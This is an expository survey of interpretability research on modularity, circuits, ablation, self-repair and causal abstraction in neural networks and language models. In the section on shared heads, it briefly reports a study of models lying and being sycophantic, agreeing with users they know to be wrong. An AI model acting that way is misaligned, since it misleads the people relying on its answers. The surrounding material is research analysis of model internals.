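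In the motion and colour networks, even the successful separation was only partial. Intact networks were about 87 per cent accurate on both tasks, and guessing would give 50. Removing the motion subspace reduced accuracy to 51 per cent on motion but only to 84 on colour. Removing the colour subspace reduced it to 56 per cent on colour but only to 85 on motion. But removing the remaining block reduced accuracy on both tasks to about 72 per cent, so each task also depended on activity outside its own subspace.

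The same networks show that a direction can carry information without the network depending on it. Saha and colleagues used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the evidence about motion, and another for colour. Each accounted for about three quarters of the variation in its kind of evidence, yet removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The networks depended on higher-dimensional subspaces, and the scores levelled off at about 15 to 20 dimensions for each function.

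### Could the map create the modules?

Saha and colleagues tested whether invertible maps could create a separation that the motion and colour networks do not have, simply by stretching and skewing the axes. For each map they had learned, they generated 100 random maps with exactly the same amounts of stretching. They also trained new maps after shuffling the correct answers. The learned maps had an average score of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for the random maps and 0.010 for those trained on shuffled answers, so flexibility alone does not produce the result. The failure with overlapping tasks supports this conclusion, because the invertible maps had just as much freedom there.

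The scores may be somewhat inflated by the way Saha and colleagues selected M. During training, they repeatedly estimated how much removing each block would harm its own task, and they kept the version with the largest total estimated harm. The final scores come from new trials, which limits the problem, and this selection is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.261 and 0.010.

The controls show that the separation depends on something in the network, but they do not rule out other maps that would also work. Many methods that match a proposed function to patterns of activity share this limitation. The researchers also chose the two functions in advance, so their method can test whether a given pair is separable but cannot discover which functions a network has.

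### Content, style, grammar and meaning

Saha and colleagues also studied larger networks trained by others, including Swin-Base, a transformer for images. They wanted to know whether it separates a picture's content, such as a cat on a chair, from its style. They made training images by repainting 800 photographs in each of 800 styles. Contrastive training of M brought images of the same scene together in the content block and images in the same style together in the style block.

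The test used 100 new scenes in 100 new styles. For each image, Saha and colleagues found the 99 nearest images in each block. With the invertible map, an image's neighbours in the style block shared its style 16.1 times as often as its neighbours in the content block did. Its neighbours in the content block shared its content 5.3 times as often as those in the style block did. A rotation gave ratios of 7.2 and 2.6, while reordering the units barely separated style from content, with ratios of 1.1 and 1.0. Most of the other image networks showed the same pattern, but in the ResNet family style was hard to isolate with any of the maps.

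They found a similar result for grammar and meaning in language models. In GPT-2 XL, the largest model they tried, they compared paraphrases of a sentence with sentences that shared its grammatical pattern but used different words. With the invertible map, the meaning block was about 95 per cent less successful than the grammar block at finding a sentence with the same pattern. The grammar block was 79 per cent less successful than the meaning block at finding a paraphrase, though part of this gap may arise because paraphrases often repeat words. Reordering the units gave neither block an advantage.

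Saha and colleagues removed subspaces and measured the effect on behaviour only in the recurrent networks, although they write in the abstract that content and style, and grammar and meaning, "dissociate under subspace ablation". Their results for images and language are based on retrieval, meaning which images or sentences are close together in each block. They acknowledge that the next step is to remove the content subspace and see whether the network loses its ability to recognise objects but can still judge texture. Until someone does this, the results show that the two kinds of information are separable, but not that the network uses them separately. The motion and colour directions show how much separability and separate use can differ.

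The controls for images do rebut the objection that the map creates the separation. When Saha and colleagues shuffled the labels for content and style, all the ratios fell to about 1. They also tried to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's category, such as "seven". The content determines the category, so the two cannot be independent, and the method failed to separate them, as expected.

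In a test on brain scans, the style subspace better predicted activity in V1 and V2, while the content subspace better predicted activity in higher visual areas. Subspaces may also matter for the study of language in the brain, where researchers have looked for voxels that respond to grammar but not to word meaning, or the reverse, without finding a reliable separation. Saha and colleagues note that the two might still separate at another level of description, such as patterns spread over the same voxels, though they could not determine this from the published scans they used.

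### Networks trained to be modular

Ordinary training may not produce modules, but researchers can add a rule that encourages them. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes training that divided each recurrent network's units into two groups and reduced the mutual information between them while the network learned its tasks. *Mutual information* measures how much one can learn about one group's activity from the other's, and it is zero if the groups are independent.

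One task required the network to remember two independent items. A network trained without the extra rule did not assign one group of units to each item, and its units responded to mixtures of the two. With the rule, the groups specialised, and their functions separated before their connections did. Béna and Goodman had fixed the wiring and found that functions separated only under extreme conditions. Here, a functional division helped to bring about a structural one. The tasks were fairly simple, and the researchers chose the two groups in advance, so training did not have to determine the number of modules.

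Another option is to penalise connections. Béna and Goodman discuss two projects in which networks became structurally modular when their units had positions in space and training penalised their connections, but both projects also needed a further technique. The penalty may therefore not be enough by itself.

### Communities of parts in language models

Large language models have many more parts and functions than these small networks. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, looked for modular structure in three related models, Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna, each with about 7 billion weights. They use "module" to mean a single table of weights, such as one of those in an attention layer, and *community* to mean a group of tables that serve similar skills. Their communities are therefore closer to modules in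 the sense used here.

They found the communities in four steps:

1. ChatGPT 3.5 labelled up to 100 questions from each of 174 sets of multiple-choice questions with the skills needed to answer them.
2. For each set, Bhandari and colleagues removed weights that seemed unimportant for its questions and recorded how much of each table survived.
3. They combined the two results to estimate how strongly each skill depended on each table.
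4. They linked tables that served similar skills, and used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting network into communities.

Two tables in this network can have a strong link because the same skills depend on both, even if neither sends its output directly to the other. Because the links are not connections in the model, the communities are evidence of functional grouping but don't show whether the model's wiring is modular.

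The communities of tables had distinct mixtures of skills, but skills that depended on similar tables did not fall into the categories psychologists would expect, such as memory, language and social cognition. This mismatch doesn't rule out modules for functions that nobody has named.

Bhandari and colleagues then trained the models further on the skills of a community, changing only that community's tables. If the community were a specialised module for those skills, this should work better than changing the same number of tables chosen at random. The weights changed more, but accuracy was not clearly higher. Changing all the tables gave the highest accuracy.

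This counts against a strict assignment of skills to groups of tables, but it is weaker evidence than an ablation. Further training can teach a model a new way to do a task, possibly by changing tables that played little part in the old way. The method is also coarse, since a single table contains millions of weights and may serve many functions through different subspaces. The skill labels depend on a language model's judgement of what each question requires.

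### A workspace without its own units

Some functions may depend on a scattered set of directions rather than on their own group of tables or units. In neuroscience, *global workspace* theory holds that the brain has many specialised processors working in parallel, and that a small amount of information becomes available to all of them at once. People can report this information and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something with the same role in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

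They began with information that the model could put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream would affect the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 passages:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Multiplying J by the model's final readout gives one direction for each word or piece of a word in the vocabulary. Activity along a direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the corresponding word or piece now or later. Averaging over many passages is meant to separate a general tendency to mention something from the effects of a particular context. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as all activity that combines a small number of these directions, each with a positive strength.

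The J-space is a set of directions rather than an ordinary subspace. The vocabulary has more entries than the residual stream has dimensions, so the directions together may span the whole stream. In an invited commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache write that these directions lie in the same units that carry everything else and are "not even a linear subspace" (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). Saha and colleagues could remove the same block on every trial, but removing every J-space direction might erase all of the activity. An experimenter therefore has to find and remove the few directions that are active on a particular input. How many to include is partly an arbitrary choice.

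Dehaene and colleagues describe an experiment in which the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped the J-space direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French and gave the franc, not the peseta, as the country's currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The information that guided its automatic choice of words must have been at least partly separate from the information it used to answer questions.

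The researchers also removed the most active J-space directions. The model kept most of its basic abilities but did worse on tasks that needed flexible reasoning. This is only half of a double dissociation, which would also require an intervention that disrupted automatic processing but left flexible reasoning intact. Without that other half, flexible reasoning may have suffered simply because it is more demanding. The exchange of languages is more convincing because it replaced one specific answer with another, which general damage would not do.

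The workspace also has a rough location in the network's depth, in the middle layers. Readouts from about the first third of the layers were mostly noise, and in the last few layers the J-space shifted to representing the word the model was about to produce. In the layers between, the J-space accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in any layer's activity, so the workspace shares its units with everything else those layers represent.

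A workspace also lacks a property that philosophers and psychologists often expect of a module, *encapsulation*, which means having little access to information outside itself. Gurnee and colleagues report that J-space directions interact with more of the model's weights than other directions do, as one would expect if many processes read from the J-space and write to it. They found no obviously separate input processors like those the theory describes in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache think that the brain probably has dedicated workspace cells with long connections, because physical wiring imposes limits that a computer does not have. If they are right, the workspace role has dedicated parts in the brain but not in the language model.

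## Whether circuits are definite parts of a network

Researchers often try to explain how a language model does a particular task by looking for a *circuit*, a subset of the model's parts and connections that they think carries out the task. A circuit can include one attention head and leave out others in the same layer, so it might match a function more closely than a whole layer or table of weights can. It is a definite part of the network only if researchers can say what belongs to it and their answer does not depend too much on the method they used to find it.

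### Three tests for a circuit

Researchers usually expect a circuit to be sufficient for the task, necessary for it, and free of idle parts. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) defined measures of these properties in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Let F(M) be the whole model's average score on the task, and let F(C) be its score when the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit C.

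- *Faithfulness*: F(C) is close to F(M).
- *Completeness*: for any set K of parts in the circuit, F(C without K) is close to F(M without K).
- *Minimality*: for every part v in the circuit, there is some set K such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's score substantially.

Completeness requires, among other things, that the network fail at the task without the circuit. If the removed set K is the whole circuit C, nothing is left of the circuit to do the task, so the rest of the model should be unable to do it either.

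The other choices of K matter because networks can contain spare parts. Suppose a network has two copies of the same mechanism and answers correctly if either one works. One copy is a faithful circuit by itself. But if an experimenter removes that copy from both the circuit and the network, the circuit has nothing left while the network still answers correctly, so the circuit is incomplete. A circuit with both copies is complete and also minimal, although removing a part of one copy makes a difference only after the other copy is gone.

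### How GPT-2 small finds the recipient

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the *indirect object* of "gave". Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes such sentences, using 15 templates with varying names, places and objects. They compared the two names' *logits*, which are the scores the model gives possible next words before converting them into probabilities. The recipient's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, and a difference of that size makes the recipient about 35 times as probable as the other name.

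A person could do the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. To find out whether GPT-2 does something similar, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from its output. They used *path patching*, a form of activation patching that changes what one head sends to chosen later parts and holds the other heads fixed. They first found the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. (The layers in the table count from 0.)

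| Class | Heads | Layers | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | 2, 4 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "and" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | 0, 3 | Look back from the second "John" to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | 5, 6 | Signal the same repeat by looking back to the "and" after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | 7, 8 | Pass the signal to the last word, "to", and turn later heads away from "John" |
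| Name-mover heads | 3 | 9, 10 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name-mover heads | 2 | 10, 11 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover heads | 8 | 9, 10, 11 | Raise the score of "Mary" if the name movers stop working |

The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. Wang and colleagues guess that the negative heads make the model's prediction less confident, which would lower the training loss when the prediction is wrong.

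Further experiments tested what particular heads do, such as whether the name movers copy whatever name they attend to. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name was among a name mover's five highest-scoring words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads turned out to send two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for where that name first occurred. The researchers reversed each signal by substituting activity from altered sentences. The difference between the logits was roughly

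2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 for the correct position and −1 for the reversed one, and t is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the reversed one. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The position matters more than the name. GPT-2 therefore follows the three steps only loosely, because it mainly passes along a location instead of crossing a name off a list.

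If the model depends on detecting repeated names, as the circuit suggests, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the inserted sentence mentioned John instead. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this way to cause errors without knowing the circuit.

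### Where the indirect-object circuit ends

The circuit passes the first test fairly well, since it achieves 87 per cent of the model's average logit difference. But Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left every block of ordinary units in place. When they removed all the blocks after the first layer, the model could not do the task. The 26 heads are therefore enough only if much of the rest of the network keeps working.

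Completeness was harder to satisfy. The scores of the circuit and the full model fell by similar amounts when the experimenters removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads. But a search for the most damaging sets found some that made the two scores differ by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. Every head passed the minimality test, although the least important one changed the score by only about 1 per cent.

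The core of the circuit is well supported, but which other heads to include is partly a matter of choice. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the whole model's score, compared with a gap of 0.46 for the full circuit. Faithfulness alone would therefore favour the smaller circuit, even though removing random sets of heads readily shows that it is incomplete. The number of backup heads also depends on a 2 per cent threshold that Wang and colleagues call arbitrary. The conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* counts 28 heads in the circuit instead of 26.

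### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident when they removed all three name movers to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over. Before the removal, four of the eight heads they labelled as backups resembled weak name movers, two copied both names equally, one preferred the subject's first mention, and one attended to the second mention and lowered the subject's score.

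Ablating one head at a time is a poor way to find backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares two rankings of the 141 heads other than the three name movers, one by the effect of ablating each head in the intact model and one by how much each head's importance grows after the name movers are removed. The first ranking places a backup head above a non-backup head 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The second does so 94 per cent of the time.

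Compensation also occurs in other tasks. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a version of the language model Chinchilla with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a certain person plays. They distinguished a part's *direct effect*, which is what its output adds to the score of the predicted word, from its *total effect*, which also includes how later parts react. In most cases, ablating an important layer lowered the score by less than the layer's direct effect, which suggests that later parts made up for some of the loss.

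A later attention layer often made up part of the difference by contributing more than usual. Late blocks of ordinary units, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two changes together made up about 70 per cent of the loss. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads arise from *dropout*, a training method that switches off random units so that a network learns to work without them. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so self-repair must have at least one other cause.

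In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked at single heads across ordinary text. If a head had a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowered the score by only 0.2, they counted the 0.3 difference as self-repair. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but the amount varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the score rose after an ablation.

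Some of this repair needs no spare part at all. Before the final readout, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, S. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the same step enlarges everything that remains. If S′ is the size after the ablation, the score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original score − (S/S′) × direct effect

If the score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, ablation changes the score by 0.2 − 0.51, or −0.31. The loss is 0.19 smaller than the expected 0.5, although no later head behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair. A small loss after ablation is therefore poor evidence that a head is unimportant or that it has a backup.

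On Cummins's account of functions, whether backup heads belong to the circuit depends on which capacity one wants to explain. One may hardly need to mention them to explain how the intact model names the recipient, but must include them to explain how it still does so after damage. Similarly, a car's spare wheel doesn't help explain how the car normally rolls, but it does explain why the car can continue its journey after a puncture.

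### How the method of ablation changes the score

The figure of 87 per cent also depends on how Wang and colleagues removed the rest of the heads. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three different names, and distinguished between positions in the sentence. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other methods:

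- Ablating the connections between heads, instead of whole heads, gave much higher scores.
- Substituting activity from one other sentence, instead of an average, gave lower scores.
- Ablating at every position, instead of only those outside the circuit, also gave lower scores.

Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit's output favoured the right name by a wider margin than the whole model's did, and others scored below 0, meaning that the circuit's output favoured the wrong name. The combination that best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it, with particular connections at particular positions, had a median score well above 100 per cent.

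A circuit's score even depends on whether one averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100 per cent if one averages first. If one first calculates a percentage for each sentence, the results are 75 and 200, and the circuit scores 137.5 per cent. In the real data, scores varied so much between sentences that Miller and colleagues think the circuit matches the model on average but not in many individual cases.

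Miller and colleagues explain part of this sensitivity with a tiny transformer whose workings are known because its weights were compiled from a short program. At each position, the program gives the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about positions, which is the same for every input. Substituting activity from another input leaves this information intact, so the connection seems unnecessary. Setting the connection to zero destroys the information, and the program fails. Three automatic methods recovered the circuit perfectly, but only when the researchers defined the correct circuit using the same kind of ablation as the methods.

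Some researchers conclude that a task has no best circuit until the ablation method is specified. This is a limited problem when the methods test different tasks, because a researcher can choose between those tasks openly. Replacing a head's output with an average preserves the information that some name should come next, while setting it to zero does not, so these two methods test slightly different tasks. The order of averaging does not change the task, so a claim that holds under only one order is fragile. Even with a fixed method, several circuits may fit equally well.

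### The same heads in different tasks

Different tasks can use many of the same heads, so circuits may not be separate parts of a network. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the indirect-object task with one about coloured objects, using the larger GPT-2 Medium. In the second task, the model reads that a table has a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on it, and must give the colour of the pencil. Among the most important 2 per cent of heads for each task, 25 of 32 were the same.

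In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and late mover heads copy one of the candidates. The tasks differ mainly in the heads between these. In the names task, inhibition heads steer the movers' attention away from particular words. In the colours task, other heads gather information about the object in question and use it to direct the movers' attention to the right place. Stopping these heads from attending to the question reduced accuracy from 49.6 to 35 per cent, about the level expected from guessing among three colours.

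The inhibition heads were active in the colours task too, but they spread their signal over all the colours and so did not help. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the names task, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. This is much stronger evidence of reuse than a count of shared heads, because the adjustment affected later heads in the way expected from the names circuit. But Merullo and colleagues also report almost no overlap in GPT-2 small between the names circuit and one that completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

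Counting the parts that circuits share can overstate how much computation they share. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found 17 parts common to the circuits for several tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, of which 14 were whole blocks of ordinary units and three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the start of the text, while the other two attended to the words that mattered for the current task and so may have a general-purpose role. But the paper also points out that two tasks can share a head or block without sharing any computation, because they may use different features inside it.

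A shared head might also change its role. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) separates two ways this could happen. The head may respond to different facts in different tasks, or its output may affect later parts differently. Burnston made a similar proposal about the visual area MT, and here too researchers must be able to predict which task produces which role.

Heads shared by two behaviours may also be enough to produce either one without being the only way to produce it. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares lying with *sycophancy*, in which a model agrees with a user who is wrong. For each behaviour, the paper lists the √N most important of a model's N heads, so about one head should appear in both lists by chance. (With 1,024 heads, each list has 32, and the expected overlap is 32 × 32/1,024 = 1.) In the largest models, the shared heads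 were sufficient to produce the behaviour but not uniquely necessary for it, as would be true of either of two identical sets of heads.

### The same function in different heads

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models short texts about the contents of seven boxes. A text might begin with "the peach is in Box 1", continue with "Put the watch into Box 1", and end with a question about what Box 1 contains. To answer, the model has to combine a description that places the peach in the box with an instruction that adds the watch.

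Using path patching, Tang and colleagues found a circuit for each in CodeLlama-13B, a model trained largely on code. Both circuits have four groups of heads. Early heads in Group D connect an object's position to a box, Groups C and B pass the position on, and late heads in Group A retrieve the object. The circuits share a fair number of heads in Groups A and B but very few in C and D.

The researchers then transferred activity between the circuits, one group at a time, and checked whether the correct objects were still among the model's most likely answers. The transfer worked best for Group D, even though the two circuits share few Group D heads and those heads act at different places in the text. The heads of one circuit could therefore stand in for those of the other. At a later step, both circuits used largely the same subspace to pass positions from Group B to Group A.

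Sharing heads is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for sharing a function. The heads in Group D have been shown to share only a kind of output that later heads can use, and they may produce it in different ways. Whether that counts as one function depends on how finely one analyses the capacity. "Connecting an object to a box" covers both sets of heads, but a description that included how they get information from the sentence might separate them.

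### The same circuit in different models

Comparing two models raises the problem in a sharper form, because they have no heads in common at all. Even two models of the same design, trained on the same text, have no reason to use the third head of a layer for the same thing. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which parts of different models might correspond:

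- *function*: they do the same thing, wherever they are;
- *position*: they are at a similar depth;
- *relations*: they interact with other parts in similar ways, as an induction head does with a previous-token head;
- *development*: they appear at a similar point in training;
- *configuration*: they have a similar geometry, for example by occupying a similar region of the space of possible weights.

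Trott tested two of these, development and position, on heads that attend to the preceding word, using Pythia models of four sizes with nine random starts for each size. In all four sizes, these heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in how strongly each model's best head attended to the preceding word. The depth of these heads was less consistent, especially between models of different sizes.

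Two models may therefore have "the same circuit" in one respect but not in another. At a minimum, the circuits must perform the same function, and Trott acknowledges that attention to the preceding word is not enough to show that they do. Two heads might attend to the same word and do different things with it.

### Graphs of features

The attention head is a practical unit for some purposes. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that only a few heads in a layer contribute much when a model must retrieve a fact from a long text, while whole layers change gradually with depth. They built a model that keeps ordinary attention in these heads and uses a kind that needs less computation in the others. With a ratio of seven such heads to each ordinary one, it performed as well on long texts as a design that mixed whole layers at three to one. The extra training may have changed what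 the heads do, but the choice of heads clearly mattered.

Still, one head can carry several features, so *circuit tracing*, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, builds circuits from features. Its units are the elements of a cross-layer transcoder. The researcher runs the model on one text, keeps the active elements, and draws a link wherever one contributes to another. An element with a strength of 3, connected to a later element by a weight of 0.5, contributes 1.5 to it. The result is an *attribution graph*. For a question about the currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo, the graph might lead from an element for Tokyo through one for Japan to one for the yen. A circuit of heads would show that information moved between words, but not what the information was.

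Contributions add up in this simple way only if the researcher treats the model's attention pattern as fixed. The graph then shows what information the heads moved but not why they attended where they did. In the indirect-object task, it would therefore omit most of the effect of the S-inhibition heads, which act by changing where the name movers attend. Each graph also covers only a single text, and it includes errors where the transcoder fails to reproduce the original model. Since elements can differ between random starts, researchers have to check the graph by intervening on the original model.

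Building circuits from features does not make the scores stable, either. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) used an earlier method to build feature circuits for two kinds of temporarily ambiguous sentence. One circuit in a Pythia model had a faithfulness of 3.48, where 1 is a perfect match, and two in a Gemma model had 0.07 and 0.23. Adding more features moved the score towards 1, but slowly and with reversals, so a small circuit can leave out much of what the model does.

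### Components of the weights

Features describe a network's activity, not the weights that produce it. *Parameter decomposition* starts from the weights and writes them as a sum of components:

W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

The aim is to find simple components, only a few of which are needed for any one input. A component can include weights that are not next to each other, and it can share weights with other components.

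Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its weights form a table with the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). This table is the sum of two components, one with the rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and the other with the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). On the input (1, 1), the layer's output is (4, 4), which comes entirely from the first component. On the input (1, −1), the output is (2, −2), which comes entirely from the second. All four weights take part in both calculations, so removing any one weight changes both outputs, while removing a component changes only one.

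The components add up to the original weights, so they leave out no part of the network, whereas an autoencoder that reconstructs activity imperfectly leaves some of it out. But the same weights can be split into components in many ways. The same table is also the sum of its two columns. If the layer receives only the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), each input needs just one column, whereas it would need both of the earlier components. The best decomposition therefore depends on the network's inputs as well as its weights. Researchers must still work out what each component does and which components in different layers work together. A rule that favours few active components might also merge two functions that usually occur together, as can happen with features.

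### Transformers with few connections

Researchers can also change the network instead of the description. In a *weight-sparse* transformer, training holds nearly all the weights at zero, so each unit takes input from only a few others. Tracing a result back two steps could involve a million paths if every unit had 1,000 inputs, but at most 100 if every unit had 10. Sparsity also discourages spreading one feature over many units, because every extra unit uses up some of the network's few connections. The circuit for a simple task may then be small enough for someone to read connection by connection.

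However, such a circuit explains the sparse model, not the models already in use. A densely connected model might do the same task differently, and Trott's distinctions apply to any comparison between the two. Restricting the connections may also make a model less capable for its size. Sparse wiring does not guarantee separate functions either, since Béna and Goodman's small networks specialised strongly only when there were almost no connections between their modules.

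A small circuit can have a backup too, but checking for one is much easier. Wang and colleagues could only sample the sets of heads to remove, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. A circuit with ten parts has 1,024 subsets, so an experimenter could test them all.

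## What shows that a proposed mapping is the right one

Researchers usually support a claim about the function of an attention head, a subspace or an area of cortex with an experiment. Most of these experiments damage the part or replace its activity, and the results nearly always have more than one explanation.

### What damage can show

Suppose that a system can no longer do F after an experimenter damages one part. That part may do F, but there are other possibilities:

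- The part supplies something that most functions need. A car with a dead battery has no working horn, but the battery isn't the horn.
- The part passes on a result that other parts produced, as V1 may do when its late activity marks out a square.
- The damage disturbs parts that are intact. Setting a unit to zero may give the next layer a pattern of activity that no real input would produce.
- F is simply more demanding than the functions that survived.
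- The part does one step of F, and the other tasks in the experiment happened not to need that step.

Damaging a part that contributes to F may also have no visible effect on F, because self-repair can hide the loss. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a related problem with patching. An experimenter can put activity from a corrupted input into a normal run, or restore normal activity in a corrupted run. If two parts are both needed, corrupting either one causes a failure, but restoring only one has no effect. If either part is enough, restoring one fixes the failure, but corrupting only one has no effect. An experimenter who uses only one of these procedures may therefore find nothing except the final output.

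Saha and colleagues describe double dissociation as the gold standard in neuroscience for showing that two functions are separate, but it does not show what the damaged parts do. For example, a processor might run a currency converter that multiplies but never subtracts and an alarm clock that subtracts but never multiplies. Cutting the multiplication circuit stops only the converter, and cutting the subtraction circuit stops only the clock. This double dissociation correctly shows that the two programs depend on different circuits, but naming the circuits after the programs would be a mistake, because one circuit multiplies and the other subtracts. Testing more programs would help, since a loan calculator that both multiplies and subtracts would fail after either cut.

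### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used a version of activation patching to trace where a language model stores facts, then edited the facts by changing a table of weights. Hase and colleagues later found that such edits can succeed even in weights where the fact is supposedly absent. This is surprising because one would expect the weights that store a fact to be the best place to change it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) discusses both results and suggests a reason for the discrepancy.

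The edit adds a list of numbers u to the table's output, in proportion to how well the input x matches another list v:

new output = Wx + (v·x)u

Suppose v·x is 1 when the text mentions the Eiffel Tower and close to 0 for other subjects. The edit then adds u to the output for the Eiffel Tower, whatever the table W contained before. If u makes later layers favour "Rome", the model will output "Rome" as the tower's location. Such an edit can work wherever the input identifies the tower and the output can still influence the answer, so its success does not show where the model had stored the tower's location.

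Makelov and colleagues also cite findings that editing one fact often fails to change others that follow from it. This is further evidence that an edit can succeed without replacing the information the model normally uses.

### Swapping the variables of an algorithm

In a more demanding experiment, researchers predict exactly how the output should change, which requires an explicit algorithm. *Causal abstraction* is a formal framework for such experiments. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for research on how networks work, and warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to a network's internal workings.

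In this framework, an alignment map pairs the variables of an algorithm with states of the network. The algorithm describes the network correctly if changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching states.

Two-digit addition illustrates how to test a proposed mapping. Adding 38 and 45 involves carrying a 1, but adding 12 and 21 does not. Without the carried 1, 38 + 45 would come out as 73 instead of 83. So if some state of a network represents the carried digit, copying that state from the run on 12 + 21 into the run on 38 + 45 should make the network answer 73. An answer of 33 or 90 would count against the proposal, even though the swap had an effect.

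More generally, let the algorithm calculate a variable v = f(x) from the input x, and then the output g(x, v). For a *base* input b and a *source* input s, the algorithm predicts that the output after a swap will be

g(b, f(s))

Researchers swap the matching states for many pairs of inputs and measure how often the network's output agrees. This proportion is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

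*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree exactly under corresponding interventions even when nothing shows where in the network each variable is. To locate the variables, a researcher must also require the map to give each variable its own block of units or coordinates.

Early work paired variables with groups of units. Because a feature may instead be a direction across many units, Geiger and colleagues developed *distributed alignment search*, which looks for a suitable rotation of the layer's axes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the method, which works as follows:

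1. Choose a layer, and decide how many coordinates to give each variable.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate both states of the layer.
3. Copy the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, reverse the rotation, and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the rotation to bring the output closer to the algorithm's prediction, and repeat with other pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed.
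5. Measure the accuracy on pairs that played no part in the training.

The rotation is the same kind of map as in Saha and colleagues' second test for modules, but here the experimenter has to predict both the loss of a function and the new output.

### Two ways to compute exclusive-or

*Exclusive-or* is true when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is true. One way to compute it is to work out "a or b" and "a and b", then check whether the first is true and the second false. Another is to work out "a without b" and "b without a", then check whether either is true.

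| Input (a, b) | a or b | a and b | a without b | b without a | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a network whose middle layer has two units, one for "a or b" and one for "a and b", the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both put that layer in the state (1, 0). The variables "a without b" and "b without a" have different values for these two inputs, so no map, however complicated, can recover them from the layer. The layer's activity alone is therefore enough to rule out the method that uses these variables.

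A wider layer might have four units, h₁ to h₄, one for each of the middle columns of the table. The output could depend on h₁ − h₂ or on h₃ + h₄, with any result above 0.5 counting as true. The two expressions are equal for all four inputs, so neither the network's answers nor its normal activity can show which one it uses.

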